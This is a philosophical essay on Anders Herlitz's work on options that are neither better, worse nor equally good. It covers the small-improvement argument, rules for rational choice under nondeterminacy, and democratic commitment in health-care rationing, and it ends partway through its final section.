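# Anders Herlitz on choosing between options that are neither better, worse nor equally good

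## The argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equally good

Anders Herlitz is a Swedish philosopher at Lund University and the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He studies choices in which the relevant reasons neither make one option better nor make the two equally good, and he asks what could justify choosing one of them. Many of his cases come from health care, where officials must weigh longer lives against better ones. More recently, Herlitz (2025) extended the question to cost-effectiveness analysis in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*.

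People usually assume that if we can compare two things at all, the first is better than the second, worse, or equally good. Philosophers call this the trichotomy thesis. The corresponding claim about length, weight or age is hard to doubt. Herlitz's work rests on the claim that the thesis is false of goodness. This claim needs an argument, because someone who cannot say which of two careers is better may not have thought about it for long enough.

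### Nondeterminacy and its rival explanations

Herlitz calls this failure nondeterminacy. He defines it in his own chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection he edited with the philosopher Henrik Andersson. Two options are nondeterminate in their ranking, with respect to some standard, when it is not determinately true that the first does better by that standard, nor that it does worse, nor that the two do equally well. The comparison must specify a standard. Paris, for example, is not simply better than Slough, though it may well be better as a place for a romantic weekend.

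The relation is irreflexive, meaning that no option is nondeterminate with itself, since everything is exactly as good as itself. It is symmetric, so if x is nondeterminate with y, then y is nondeterminate with x. It is not transitive, so x can be nondeterminate with y, and y with z, while x is better than z. Equality is transitive, so if x equals y and y equals z, then x equals z. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

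Writers in this field use its terms inconsistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some call two things incommensurable only when no ranking of them is possible, while others use the word for comparison problems in general. Herlitz (2019) lists incommensurability, indeterminacy and parity as kinds of nondeterminacy. In *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, Herlitz (2024) instead uses "incommensurability" for the whole category, with a definition that matches the one above almost word for word.

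Philosophers disagree about why nondeterminacy occurs. Joseph Raz holds that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Ruth Chang holds that they can be on a par, which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument starts from a novelist and a poet, neither of whom is better and who are not equals. If the novelist is made worse in small steps, each along a single dimension, the result is eventually a writer who is clearly worse than the poet and therefore comparable with the poet. Chang holds that a small change of this sort cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the original novelist must also be comparable with the poet. Luke Elson and others have questioned this step, which looks much like the old puzzle about removing grains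 from a heap.

Derek Parfit's explanation is close to Chang's. He thought the relations "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" can each be imprecise, so two writers can be imprecisely equal, and a slightly better version of one can still be imprecisely equal to the other.

John Broome thinks all of this is vagueness. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection compares a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples are definitely not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. Broome treats a vague standard as a set of exact ones, and counts a statement as definitely true when it is true on every exact standard. On each exact standard, the first of two options is better than the second, worse or equally good. The statement "it is better, worse or equally good"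 is therefore definitely true, even when none of its three parts is. So the trichotomy thesis is true on Broome's view but false on Raz's and Chang's.

Broome once had a quick argument that vagueness leaves no room for parity or incomparability. It relied on the collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, while Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Elson refuted the principle with an example about his holiday preferences. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and cares about size in no other way. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not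 large. Broome accepts the counterexample. A weaker principle, which concludes only that Y is definitely either better or equally good, avoids the counterexample and would also rule out parity and incomparability. Andersson and Herlitz were among those who proposed it, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

### Why Herlitz takes no side

Despite that history, Herlitz stays neutral on vagueness in his chapter. He sets aside the question of what explains nondeterminacy and defines it so that all parties can agree that it occurs. He and Andersson defend this neutrality by arguing that the dispute has reached an impasse and that its outcome would not help anyone who has a choice to make.

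Andersson and Herlitz reach their conclusion by working through Chang's two arguments against vagueness. One appeals to how the cases feel. People are about as willing to call a borderline bald man bald as not bald, but they will readily say that Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo and balk at saying that he is. Andersson and Herlitz reply that this argument contrasts a predicate applied to one person, "bald", with a comparison between two, "more creative". The proper parallel is to ask which of two balding men is balder, Harry, who has more hair but in patches, or Curly, who has less hair but evenly spread. People may well react to this question as they do to Mozart and Michelangelo, even though it looks like a case of ordinary vagueness.

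Chang's other argument is that an arbitrary decision, such as a coin toss, would be enough to classify the borderline man but not to settle whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy. In the moral case, it would leave something unresolved, which Chang calls a resolutional remainder. Andersson and Herlitz reply with counterexamples to this distinction. If something serious depended on whether Harry was called balder than Curly, tossing a coin would be wrong there too. And an apple and a pear might be on a par as an afternoon snack, yet picking one at random would leave nothing unresolved. They think the remaining dispute is about whether to define vagueness so that it excludes resolutional remainders.

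So they sort the cases by what a person may reasonably do. Nondeterminacy is *dispositive* when the fact that an option is not determinately worse than another is enough to make it reasonable to choose. It is *non-dispositive* when a reasonable choice needs some further reason, which on Chang's view a person can create by committing to one option. Nondeterminacy is dispositive in the choice of a snack but not in the choice between law and an academic career. As a rough test, they look at how much is at stake and how much effort it would take to find a further reason. The answer can vary with the person, since the choice between the same apple and pear might matter little to a musician absorbed in her work but more to someone who cares about getting small decisions right.

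This is a sensible way to divide the cases, though its authors admit the test is rough. It doesn't settle cases where the stakes are high and finding a reason would take a lot of effort, as is often true of rationing in a large health service.

### The small-improvement argument

None of this shows that nondeterminacy exists. The usual argument for it goes back to work on preferences in the 1950s, and Raz, Parfit, Chang and others later applied it to value. Andersson and Herlitz set the argument out as follows, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A.

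1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose that A and B were equally good. Then anything better than A would also be better than B. By the second premise, A+ is better than A, so it would also be better than B. But by the third premise it is not, so A and B are not equally good. By the first premise, A is also neither better nor worse than B, so none of the three relations holds between them.

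In Herlitz's chapter, a woman named Cleo is choosing between the diplomatic corps and a career as a civil rights lawyer. Her reasons do not make either career better than the other. She then learns that the diplomatic salary is slightly higher than she had thought. She values money, so this improves the diplomatic option, but it hardly settles which career she should choose. If the careers had been exactly equally good before, the higher salary would have settled the choice by making the diplomatic career better.

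### Anna, Ben and Charles

Herlitz (2016) gives a more exacting version of the argument in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, which examines the idea that health services should give priority to whoever needs care most. He argues that need has at least two components. One is health shortfall, or how far a person falls short of a life in full health up to the age of 120. The other is capacity to benefit, or how much health a person would gain from treatment. He measures both in something like quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in worse health as a fraction. He writes a person's need as a pair of numbers, with shortfall first.

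Anna has a spinal injury from a car accident. She will be paralysed from the waist down without treatment but will recover completely with it. Her need is (20, 20). Ben has severe paranoid schizophrenia. He cannot work, finds it very hard to form relationships and is often depressed, and treatment would help him only a little. His need is (50, 5). Ben is much worse off than Anna, but she would benefit much more from treatment.

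Suppose the best formula for combining the two numbers makes Anna's and Ben's needs equal. Herlitz does not name a formula, but one that gives shortfall half the weight of benefit would do this. Anna would score 10 + 20 and Ben 25 + 5, which is 30 each. Charles was in the same accident as Anna and has the same injury, plus a bruised shoulder. His need is (20.00001, 20), so the same formula gives him 30.000005 and puts him ahead of Ben. The extra shortfall from the bruise is about five minutes of healthy life.

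Herlitz finds it unbelievable that a bruise could settle whether a large capacity to benefit matters more than a large shortfall. Charles's need is greater than Anna's but not greater than Ben's, so Anna's and Ben's needs are not equal. The "improvement" here makes someone worse off because the comparison is of needs. The three cases also show why nondeterminacy is not transitive. Anna's need is nondeterminate with Ben's, and Ben's with Charles's, yet Charles plainly needs more than Anna.

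The second premise is the most secure, since Charles has everything that Anna has and a bruise as well. Herlitz defends the first by inviting doubters to choose their own figures, because anyone who believes in a complete ranking must accept that at least one pair of dissimilar people have exactly equal needs. This holds for any formula that trades off shortfall and benefit smoothly. It fails for a rule that ranks people by shortfall alone and uses benefit only to break ties, because under that rule no two dissimilar people come out equal. But the rule would let five minutes of extra shortfall outweigh twenty years of benefit, and few people who balk at Charles's bruise will want it.

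The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, the third. A defender of complete rankings can say that if two needs are exactly equal, adding even a bruise to one makes it greater, and that this sounds absurd only because nobody ever knows that two needs are exactly equal. Herlitz calls this position imposing determinacy. He objects that it treats Ben unfairly by ranking his need below Charles's when it is not lower. But this objection presupposes that the relation between their needs is indeterminate, so it cannot be used to show that it is. At this point the argument rests only on intuition, though the intuition is widely shared and stronger about Charles and Ben than about most of the pairs in the literature.

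### What the argument leaves open

Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objected that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vagueness. Andersson and Herlitz count Johan Gustafsson among those who argue similarly. If "needs care more than" is vague, it may be indeterminate whether Anna's need exceeds Ben's and whether Charles's does. In that case the first and third premises are not true. They only seem true because their opposites are not definitely true either.

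The objection has some force against Herlitz's 2016 paper. He concludes there that the trichotomy thesis should be rejected whatever the right explanation is, even if it is vagueness, and this does not follow on Broome's account of vagueness. His later definition fixes the mistake by adding the word "determinately", and his 2024 article restates the argument to match. Neither A nor B is determinately better than the other, A+ is determinately better than A, and A+ is not determinately better than B, so A and B are not determinately equally good. Espinoza can accept every step of this version, but its conclusion is more modest, and someone who believes the trichotomy thesis can accept it too.

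Flanigan and Halstead take the objection further by using epistemicism, a different theory of vagueness on which vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. For example, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If epistemicism is right, one of the three ordinary relations holds between Anna's need and Ben's, so the options are comparable. Herlitz comes closest to replying in the introduction to the collection, with the general remark that the problem is not lack of knowledge, since further study and expert advice would not settle such cases. The remark is not aimed at Flanigan and Halstead, and it does little against epistemicism, whose supporters also think that no inquiry would find the boundary.

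He is more convincing on the practical point that he and Andersson make about explanations in general. A doctor cannot act on a fact that nobody can know, so whether such a fact exists should make little difference to her. Perhaps it makes some difference, because if there is a hidden ranking, she can estimate how likely it is that Ben's need is greater and use that to decide. She can't do this if the needs are on a par, because then neither need is greater.

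Raleigh objects to the assumption that joins the premises, which is that whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. Without it, someone could hold that Anna's need equals Ben's, that Ben's equals Charles's, and that Charles's is greater than Anna's. This is odd, but it keeps the ranking complete, meaning that every pair stands in one of the three ordinary relations. The premises show that completeness and transitivity cannot both be kept, so they count against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity.

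Herlitz has no direct answer to this. In the need paper he takes the step for granted. In his chapter he observes that cyclical rankings are generally thought a bigger problem than nondeterminacy, but he does not defend that opinion, and he grants in the same sentence that rational choice does not strictly require avoiding such rankings. His own view also faces the problem, since on his account nondeterminacy can itself lead to cyclical rankings when a second criterion is used to settle the choice.

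Herlitz has other reasons for doubting completeness. One comes from population ethics, where a series of plausible comparisons leads from a large population with excellent lives to the conclusion that a vastly larger one, with lives barely worth living, would be better. If some of those comparisons are nondeterminate, the conclusion does not follow. But Larry Temkin avoids the same conclusion by giving up transitivity, so this reason does not favour Herlitz's choice over Raleigh's alternative. The other reason is that the things people value are very different from one another, and Andersson and Herlitz put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they can always be ranked. This reason does not depend on transitivity, and it is probably Herlitz's best reply to Raleigh. However, anyone persuaded by it would already doubt completeness without the example of Charles and his bruise.

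## Rules for choosing when no option is best

The standard rule of rational choice is to take an optimal option, one at least as good as every alternative. When the top two options are nondeterminate, neither determinately meets that condition, so the rule gives no guidance. In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Herlitz examines possible replacements for the rule and tests each on the same pattern of three options.

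Herlitz gives the example of choosing a wine. Let x be a Pinot Grigio, x+ a Chablis, a slightly better white, and y a red Bordeaux. The first consideration is how much the drinker will enjoy the wine. She will determinately enjoy the Chablis more than the Pinot Grigio, but it is nondeterminate how her enjoyment of the Bordeaux compares with her enjoyment of either white. The whites are enjoyable because they are light and refreshing, while the red is enjoyable because it is rich, and nothing determines how much each quality counts.

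### Permitting any option that nothing beats

The simplest replacement permits any option unless some alternative is better. The economist Amartya Sen calls such an option maximal and thinks that finding one is enough for a reasoned choice. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as far as anyone can and still find that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. But he can see that both are better than the destruction of all Syria, and he can sensibly choose either. Sen says that Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, could also have sensibly chosen either. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, had already noted that people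 may have to choose before they have finished judging.

Herlitz adapts the idea to cover vagueness too. An option is *determinately maximal* if it is not worse than any alternative and is not beaten on every admissible precisification of the standard. An admissible precisification makes a vague standard exact while keeping every verdict the standard already gives. For example, one could make "enjoyable" exact by giving richness more or less weight than lightness, but not by ranking the Pinot Grigio above the Chablis.

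The condition about precisifications excludes some options that no single rival determinately beats. Suppose three job candidates score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two qualities, and the standard allows any weighting of the two. The third candidate beats the first on some weightings and the second on others. But on every weighting, either the first or the second scores at least 5 and the third scores 4, so the third is not determinately maximal.

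Among the wines, the Chablis and the Bordeaux are determinately maximal and the Pinot Grigio is not. The drinker therefore has a clear reason not to order the Pinot Grigio, which answers the worry that nondeterminacy makes rational choice impossible. Herlitz accepts this, but he doubts that being determinately maximal is enough to make a choice rational, and he raises three objections.

His strongest objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the drinker first chooses between the Chablis and the Bordeaux, and takes the Bordeaux. A waiter then offers to exchange it for the Pinot Grigio, and she agrees. The rule permits both choices, yet she ends up with a wine that is determinately worse than the Chablis she could have had. If the waiter now offers her the Chablis for a small fee, she has reason to pay it, and the process can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, though this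 one is weak because the rule permits her to lose money in this way but does not require it.

Herlitz gives a similar example from hospital purchasing. A buyer chooses painkillers over scrubs, and later faces a choice between the painkillers and scrubs that cost slightly more but are no better. If the options are nondeterminate each time, she may switch to the scrubs, and the hospital then pays more for them than it had to.

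A single buyer can avoid this by remembering what she turned down. Edward McClennen similarly proposes that a rational agent makes a plan and keeps to it. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests instead that she reason backwards from the later choices before making the first. But Herlitz describes a version of the problem that memory does not solve. Two officials each choose between a programme that produces more health overall and one that helps the most severely ill. Their options are the same except that the second official's programme for overall health is slightly better. If the first official funds overall health and the second funds the severely ill, both have made permitted choices, but the reverse arrangement would have achieved more. Neither official has changed her mind, so keeping to their plans does not help unless they plan together.

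Another objection is that choosing either option can leave a resolutional remainder, which Chang thinks never happens in vague cases. Zeller (2025) disagrees in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, arguing that a borderline bald man resembles bald people in some ways and people who are not bald in others, and that stipulating that he is bald does not cancel the reasons for saying that he isn't. If Zeller is right, Herlitz can make this objection without taking a side on what explains nondeterminacy. The objection does not apply to every choice, though. For most people, choosing a wine probably leaves nothing unresolved, just like choosing between an apple and a pear.

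If two options are determinately equally good, that is enough to justify taking either. Herlitz's remaining objection is that the justification is weaker when neither option is determinately at least as good as the other, and may not meet the requirements of rationality. This is the least persuasive of his three objections. A weaker justification can still be sufficient, and Sen would say that it is, because nobody can complain that Ashraf passed over something better.

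### Settling each pair by a second reason

If the ranking of two wines by enjoyment, the drinker's primary criterion, is nondeterminate, she could use a secondary criterion, such as environmental friendliness. Suppose the Pinot Grigio has the least harmful production, followed by the Bordeaux and then the Chablis. Under her rule, one wine is worse than another if it is less enjoyable, or if their ranking by enjoyment is nondeterminate and its production is more harmful.

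The rule ranks every pair, but the rankings do not fit together:

- The Chablis is better than the Pinot Grigio, because it is more enjoyable.
- The Pinot Grigio is better than the Bordeaux, because enjoyment does not decide and it is greener.
- The Bordeaux is better than the Chablis, for the same reason.

Whatever she orders, another wine on the list is better. She began with two wines that nothing determinately beat, and now she has none.

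Weightier reasons can produce the same pattern. Herlitz considers the view that one outcome is more just than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. On this view, if that test does not rank two outcomes, the more equal one is more just. Suppose three people have welfare levels of 45, 90 and 100 in outcome A, 50, 100 and 200 in outcome B, and 45, 110 and 90 in outcome C. Everyone is better off in B than in A, so B is more just than A. The test does not rank C against either A or B, so those comparisons depend on equality. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same welfare, is 0.156 in A, 0.177 in C and 0.286 in B. So A is more just than C, and C is more just than B.

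One way to remove the cycle is to count the Bordeaux as two options, Bordeaux-compared-with-Chablis and Bordeaux-compared-with-Pinot-Grigio. Broome has pointed out that this move is always available, so it needs a good reason. There is no such reason here, because a description of each wine's taste and production already includes everything the drinker cares about.

Another response is to accept the cycle and change the rule for choosing from it. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many rankings into one, have several such rules. One permits choosing any option in the smallest group whose members are not beaten by any option outside it. Herlitz has defended rules of this kind for cycles in population ethics, where they can at least exclude a fourth option that is worse than the other three. But in the wine case, the smallest such group contains all three wines, so the drinker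 may order the Pinot Grigio. Herlitz finds that doubtful, since the drinker mainly cares about enjoyment and would enjoy the Chablis more.

Herlitz (2020) argues in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice* that because cycles can arise through nondeterminacy, anyone who accepts nondeterminacy has a reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. This looks awkward for him, because the small-improvement argument, the main argument for nondeterminacy, depends on transitivity.

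The cycle only partly weakens the small-improvement argument, because it appears only in a ranking that combines two criteria. Ranking the wines by enjoyment alone, or by environmental friendliness alone, produces no cycle. The small-improvement argument uses a single standard to compare options, so an argument about enjoyment, or about need for care, can still assume transitivity for that standard. The argument is weaker when the standard is overall goodness, which might work like the drinker's rule, with some considerations counting only where others do not settle the comparison. The resulting ranking would be complete but not transitive, a possibility that Raleigh raised against the argument. Someone who is sure that "better than" is transitive can still reply that the cycle shows only that the drinker's rule is a bad account of which wine is better. But Herlitz cannot make that reply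 and also use the cycle as evidence against transitivity.

### Discarding first, then choosing

The drinker went wrong by weighing the Pinot Grigio against the Bordeaux even though the Chablis was better than the Pinot Grigio. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, examines rules that avoid this mistake, called two-step models. The chooser first discards every option that is not determinately maximal on the primary criterion, then takes the remaining option that does best on the secondary criterion. Chang's theory of commitment and Norman Daniels's theory of fair deliberation about health care both have this form. Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson propose something similar for a virtuous person, who compares the remaining options by non-moral reasons when moral reasons do not settle what to do.

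The model seems to answer all three objections to permitting any maximal option. When all the wines are available, the drinker cannot end up with the Pinot Grigio. The secondary criterion settles the choice that enjoyment alone could not. Her final choice is at least as good as every remaining option by that criterion, so it is as well justified as an ordinary best option.

With all three wines on the list, she discards the Pinot Grigio because the Chablis is more enjoyable. Of the other two the Bordeaux is greener, so she orders the Bordeaux. Now suppose the restaurant has run out of Chablis. Nothing on the list is determinately more enjoyable than the Pinot Grigio, so she no longer discards it. It is greener than the Bordeaux, and she must order it. (The printed chapter names the red wine at this last step, but the reasoning leads to the white.)

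So the drinker changes her order because the restaurant has run out of a wine that she was not going to drink. This violates *basic contraction consistency*, which requires that an option permissible in a set also be permissible in any subset that contains it. The Bordeaux is permissible among the three wines but not when the only alternative is the Pinot Grigio. Many decision theorists treat the principle as a minimum condition of rational choice. Herlitz compares a violation to ordering a double espresso and changing to a single on hearing that the café has no ice cream. The two-step model also violates the principle in the example about justice, where it selects C from all three outcomes but A when only A and C are available.

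The model does not remove the problem about sequences either. When only two options are available, it selects the same option as the rule that settles each pair separately. If the drinker chooses between the Chablis and the Bordeaux, she must take the Bordeaux. If she can then exchange it for the Pinot Grigio, she must do so, and she ends up with a wine worse than the Chablis. The permissive rule only allowed this outcome, but the model requires it unless she treats the two choices as one.

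### Restricting the secondary criterion

Herlitz's remedy is to require that a secondary criterion behave like an admissible precisification of the primary one, making it more exact without reversing any ranking it already gives. "Rich wines are better than light ones" qualifies because it specifies a weighting that "enjoyable" leaves open. It puts the Bordeaux above both whites and keeps the Chablis above the Pinot Grigio. "Light wines are better than rich ones" also qualifies, and puts both whites above the Bordeaux. Environmental friendliness does not qualify because it ranks the Pinot Grigio above the Chablis, even though the Chablis is more enjoyable.

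Suppose the secondary criterion ranks all the options completely and transitively, and is an admissible precisification of the primary one. No alternative to its top-ranked option can be determinately better on the primary criterion, because the secondary criterion would then rank that alternative higher. The secondary criterion is also itself an admissible precisification on which nothing is better than the top-ranked option. That option is therefore determinately maximal and survives the first step, so the best of the surviving options is the best of all the options. The two-step model now gives the same result as picking the top of a single complete ranking, and the top option stays at the top when other options are removed.

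This also shows that the first step no longer affects the choice. Someone who has settled on "rich wines are better" can apply that ranking directly and choose the same wine. The primary criterion matters earlier, when she decides which complete rankings she may adopt.

The drinker must also use the same secondary criterion every time. If she favours rich wines when choosing between the Chablis and the Bordeaux, but light wines when offered the Pinot Grigio, she ends up with the Pinot Grigio again. Herlitz states this requirement explicitly when he discusses sequences of choices, and it is also needed when the menu changes. If she tested a criterion only against the wines on offer, environmental friendliness would pass whenever the Chablis was missing, because it reverses no verdict about the other two. She could then order the Pinot Grigio from the short list by environmental friendliness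 and the Bordeaux from the long list by richness, which is the inconsistency the constraint was meant to prevent.

Herlitz states the remedy most fully for people who think nondeterminacy is vagueness. He also gives a parallel version for Rabinowicz's theory. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits preferring either. A secondary criterion is then admissible if it gives an order of preference that the primary criterion permits. Raz's followers, who think the options are incomparable, may not accept either version. But they could adopt a simpler condition, that the secondary criterion must give a complete and transitive ranking that never reverses a primary verdict. This condition is enough to secure contraction consistency.

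### What the restriction costs

The drawback is that unrelated reasons can no longer settle a choice. This is serious because people often turn to them when the main reasons don't settle it. If two treatments are nondeterminate in their medical merits, it seems natural to ask which patients have waited longer. But waiting time does not tend to favor the same treatment as medical merit, so it may reverse a medical verdict, just as the environment reversed a verdict about enjoyment.

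There are two ways to give such reasons some influence. The drinker could count the environment among her primary reasons. But the Chablis is more enjoyable and less green than the Pinot Grigio, so it might then no longer be determinately better. Or she could use the environment to choose between precisifications. If red wines generally do less harm, that would be a reason to adopt "rich wines are better" once and for all, even though some whites do less harm than some reds. Both approaches keep her choices consistent, but she can't pick the greener bottle case by case.

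Herlitz's chapter offers three explanations of why a secondary reason must meet his constraint, without choosing between them. The constraint may come from nondeterminacy itself. When one option is at least as good as another, that relation makes choosing the first option appropriate, and nondeterminacy might similarly make only certain methods of choosing appropriate. Comparative relations would then contain much more information than philosophers usually think. The constraint may instead come from the nature of reasons, so that a consideration is not a valid secondary reason if acting on it leads to inconsistency. Or it may be a norm of rationality, which forbids strategies that lead to inconsistent choices.

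The explanation from the nature of reasons is hard to believe in the wine case. The harm done by a vineyard seems to be a reason against buying its wine, whatever else is on the list. If the explanation is instead a norm of rationality, the reason can be genuine, but people must set it aside for the sake of consistency, and someone may fairly ask why consistency is important enough to justify that.

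Herlitz considers accepting inconsistent choices. In the chapter he says little against it, except that he expects most people to prefer a view that avoids them. Sen's work suggests a better argument for accepting them. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at the aims, values or norms behind it. In one of its examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would take an apple if there were two. In another, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people are behaving sensibly, even though their choices change when the menu grows in a way that contraction consistency forbids.

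These examples don't apply directly to the wine case. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and the guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine, but the missing Chablis changes nothing about the other wines. Sen's general point is harder to answer, because the drinker can explain her choices by her values, which makes the pattern odd but not confused. She puts enjoyment first, so she won't order a wine when a determinately more enjoyable one is available, and she considers the environment when choosing among the rest.

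Herlitz has a better defence of consistency where a choice must be justified to other people. Suppose a health service funds another group's treatment instead of cancer patients' treatment. The cancer patients then learn that the service would have funded theirs if it had also considered a third group, which it would not have funded. They could reasonably object that the third group has nothing to do with their claim to treatment.

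The problem about sequences gives even a private individual some reason to accept the constraint. If the drinker keeps the environment as her secondary criterion and takes each offer separately, she must exchange the Chablis for the Bordeaux and then the Bordeaux for the Pinot Grigio. She then has reason to pay a little to get the Chablis back, after which the same offers can start the cycle again. She can escape by remembering what she has given up, but she must then sometimes refuse an exchange that her rule requires. This would be much harder in a health service whose officials choose separately.

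## Who supplies the deciding reason in health-care rationing

A health service that wants consistent choices needs all its officials to use the same secondary criterion, and someone has to choose it. In 2016 Herlitz could not find a satisfactory answer to who should choose it. By 2023 he had concluded that the public should, through democratic institutions.

### Doctors and added principles

In his paper on need, Herlitz considered leaving the choice to doctors. A doctor who must choose between Anna, who has a spinal injury, and Ben, who has schizophrenia, might commit herself to equality and treat Ben because he is worse off. People who set priorities every day may also have a practical wisdom that ethicists lack. But the doctor on the next shift might commit herself to something else, and then Ben's treatment would depend on who was on duty. Herlitz also expected prejudice to influence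 such decisions, and noted that someone who is good at assessing illness may be bad at weighing values.

Adding a second principle would at least treat patients alike. But a principle unrelated to need is an odd supplement to a principle of need, and it can produce a cycle like the one among the wines. If total wellbeing settled the cases that need leaves open, Anna, who has a vast circle of friends, could come before Ben, who has a large family, and Ben could come before Charles, a loner. Yet Charles would come before Anna, because his need is greater than hers. Herlitz endorsed neither approach.

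Herlitz and Sadek (2021) proposed that the deciding reasons should come from the public. On their account, independent criteria such as priority for the worse off or religious freedom rule out ineligible options, and public deliberation then generates new reasons for ranking the rest. This lets the attitudes of the people affected influence the choice without overriding everything else.

### Two values and a collective commitment

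Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, applies this approach to large health budgets. He starts with two values, health maximisation and allocation by need, and argues that a service cannot rely on the first alone. A service that counted only QALYs would, for example, give 11,000 people a device that protects against short-sightedness rather than cure ten people of cancer. The cures might give each patient thirty years in full health, or 300 QALYs altogether, while the devices might raise users' health by 0.01 over a combined 33,000 years, or 330 QALYs.

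Herlitz measures how well an allocation serves need with an index borrowed from research on poverty. For each person whose expected lifetime health, y, is below a benchmark, z, he takes the proportional shortfall (z − y)/z and raises it to a power, α. The index is the sum of these results divided by the size of the population. A larger α gives more weight to the worst off. With α = 2 and a benchmark of 80 QALYs, someone who can expect 40 adds 0.25 to the sum and someone who can expect 60 adds 0.0625, so doubling the shortfall quadruples the amount added. The index rises with unmet need, but Herlitz treats a score closer to 1 as better, so his needs score must be something like one minus the index.

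He then compares these allocations:

| Allocation | Expected QALYs | Needs score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 0.5 |
| B | 20,000 | 0.7 |
| A-prime | 30,001 | 0.5 |

Option A produces more health and option B serves need better. A-prime is A with one extra QALY, which makes it better than A but not better than B. If A and B were equally good, A-prime would be better than B, so by this small-improvement argument they are not equally good. When all three are available, the health service can discard A because A-prime is better, but it still has to choose between A-prime and B.

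Herlitz argues that such hard cases are probably more common than easy ones, in reply to the objection that they are too rare to build a theory on. Officials can divide a budget in countless ways, and after they dismiss the obviously poor divisions, they still have many that are good in different ways. He has no figures for this, but it is plausible for a national budget.

Sen would let the service choose either A-prime or B. This would leave a resolutional remainder. Herlitz also objects that a decision affecting so many people needs a legitimacy that it does not get merely from being maximal.

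To find a further reason, Herlitz turns to Chang, who distinguishes given reasons from created ones. Given reasons exist regardless of what the agent wills. Some philosophers ground them in facts outside the agent, such as the painfulness of an injury, and others in the agent's desires. A created reason exists because someone commits herself to an option. Chang holds that people can create reasons only when their given reasons do not settle what to do. Cleo's given reasons do not settle whether she should become a diplomat or a lawyer, so she can create a reason to become a lawyer by committing herself to that career. She could not do this for a career that her given reasons already made worse than diplomacy.

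Herlitz takes no position on whether Chang is right about individuals, but he adapts her idea to societies. He rejects letting one person's will bind a whole society, because that would be dictatorship. He also rejects relying on Rousseau's general will, because a people might have one without knowing it, and policymakers could then pass off their own opinions as the people's. He argues that citizens must make the commitment knowingly and purposefully, through institutions such as elections, after a public debate about what sort of society they want, and that an ordinary general election is not enough. His examples are commitments to solidarity with the weak, meritocratic ideals and transparent technocracy. He thinks that societies have not yet made commitments of this kind, and that rationing will remain partly arbitrary until they do.

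He also claims that just institutions and a just process will produce just commitments, but this does not follow. Citizens could vote fairly for a meritocratic ideal that selects whichever remaining allocation does more for high earners. The first step would not prevent this, since it discards only allocations that do worse on health and need. People too ill to work would have a reasonable complaint even if the vote was fair.

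### What a public process adds

Norman Daniels developed the best-known procedural approach to rationing, "accountability for reasonableness", with James Sabin. According to *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, Daniels thinks a fair process must make decisions legitimate when people cannot agree on principles of distribution. He requires officials to rely on relevant reasons, make their decisions public, allow appeals and ensure that these conditions are enforced.

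In his 2024 article on priority setting, Herlitz argues that a process alone leaves too much open. Participants might always put men before women, or hire a more expensive contractor who does no better work. Daniels's relevance condition might exclude some such decisions, but Herlitz suspects it would do so only by bringing in substantive criteria. But if substantive criteria settled everything, citizens would have no say. Nondeterminacy gives both a role, because the criteria can rule out bad options and leave several for the public to choose from. Herlitz admits that this freedom also gives officials more room to act on their prejudices.

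Herlitz answers three objections to this view. One is that equality would be simpler, because a theory could forbid certain options and count all the others as equally good. He replies that equality is too fragile. If A and B were exactly equal, the public would have a say, but it would lose that say as soon as A was found to yield one more QALY. He calls nondeterminacy persistent because it survives such small changes.

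The objector could answer that the remaining options are all permissible without being equally good, since small changes need not affect permissibility either. But A would then remain permissible alongside A-prime, which produces more health and serves need just as well. To avoid that, the theory would have to discard every option that is worse than another, and it would then differ little from Herlitz's.

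Another objection is that a further substantive criterion, such as helping whichever population has benefited least from earlier policies, could settle the choice. Herlitz replies that using such a criterion without constraints can violate contraction consistency, as environmental friendliness did in the choice of wine.

This leaves the objection that reasons produced by a public process could do the same. Herlitz answers by distinguishing given reasons from created ones. People have to accept given reasons as they are, but they can set conditions on how they create new ones. For example, a society that gives priority to the worse off could ask its citizens to decide only how much priority to give.

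### Whether a commitment keeps choices consistent

To keep choices consistent, a commitment must rank the options completely and transitively without reversing any ranking based on the primary values. Some of Herlitz's own examples may not meet these conditions.

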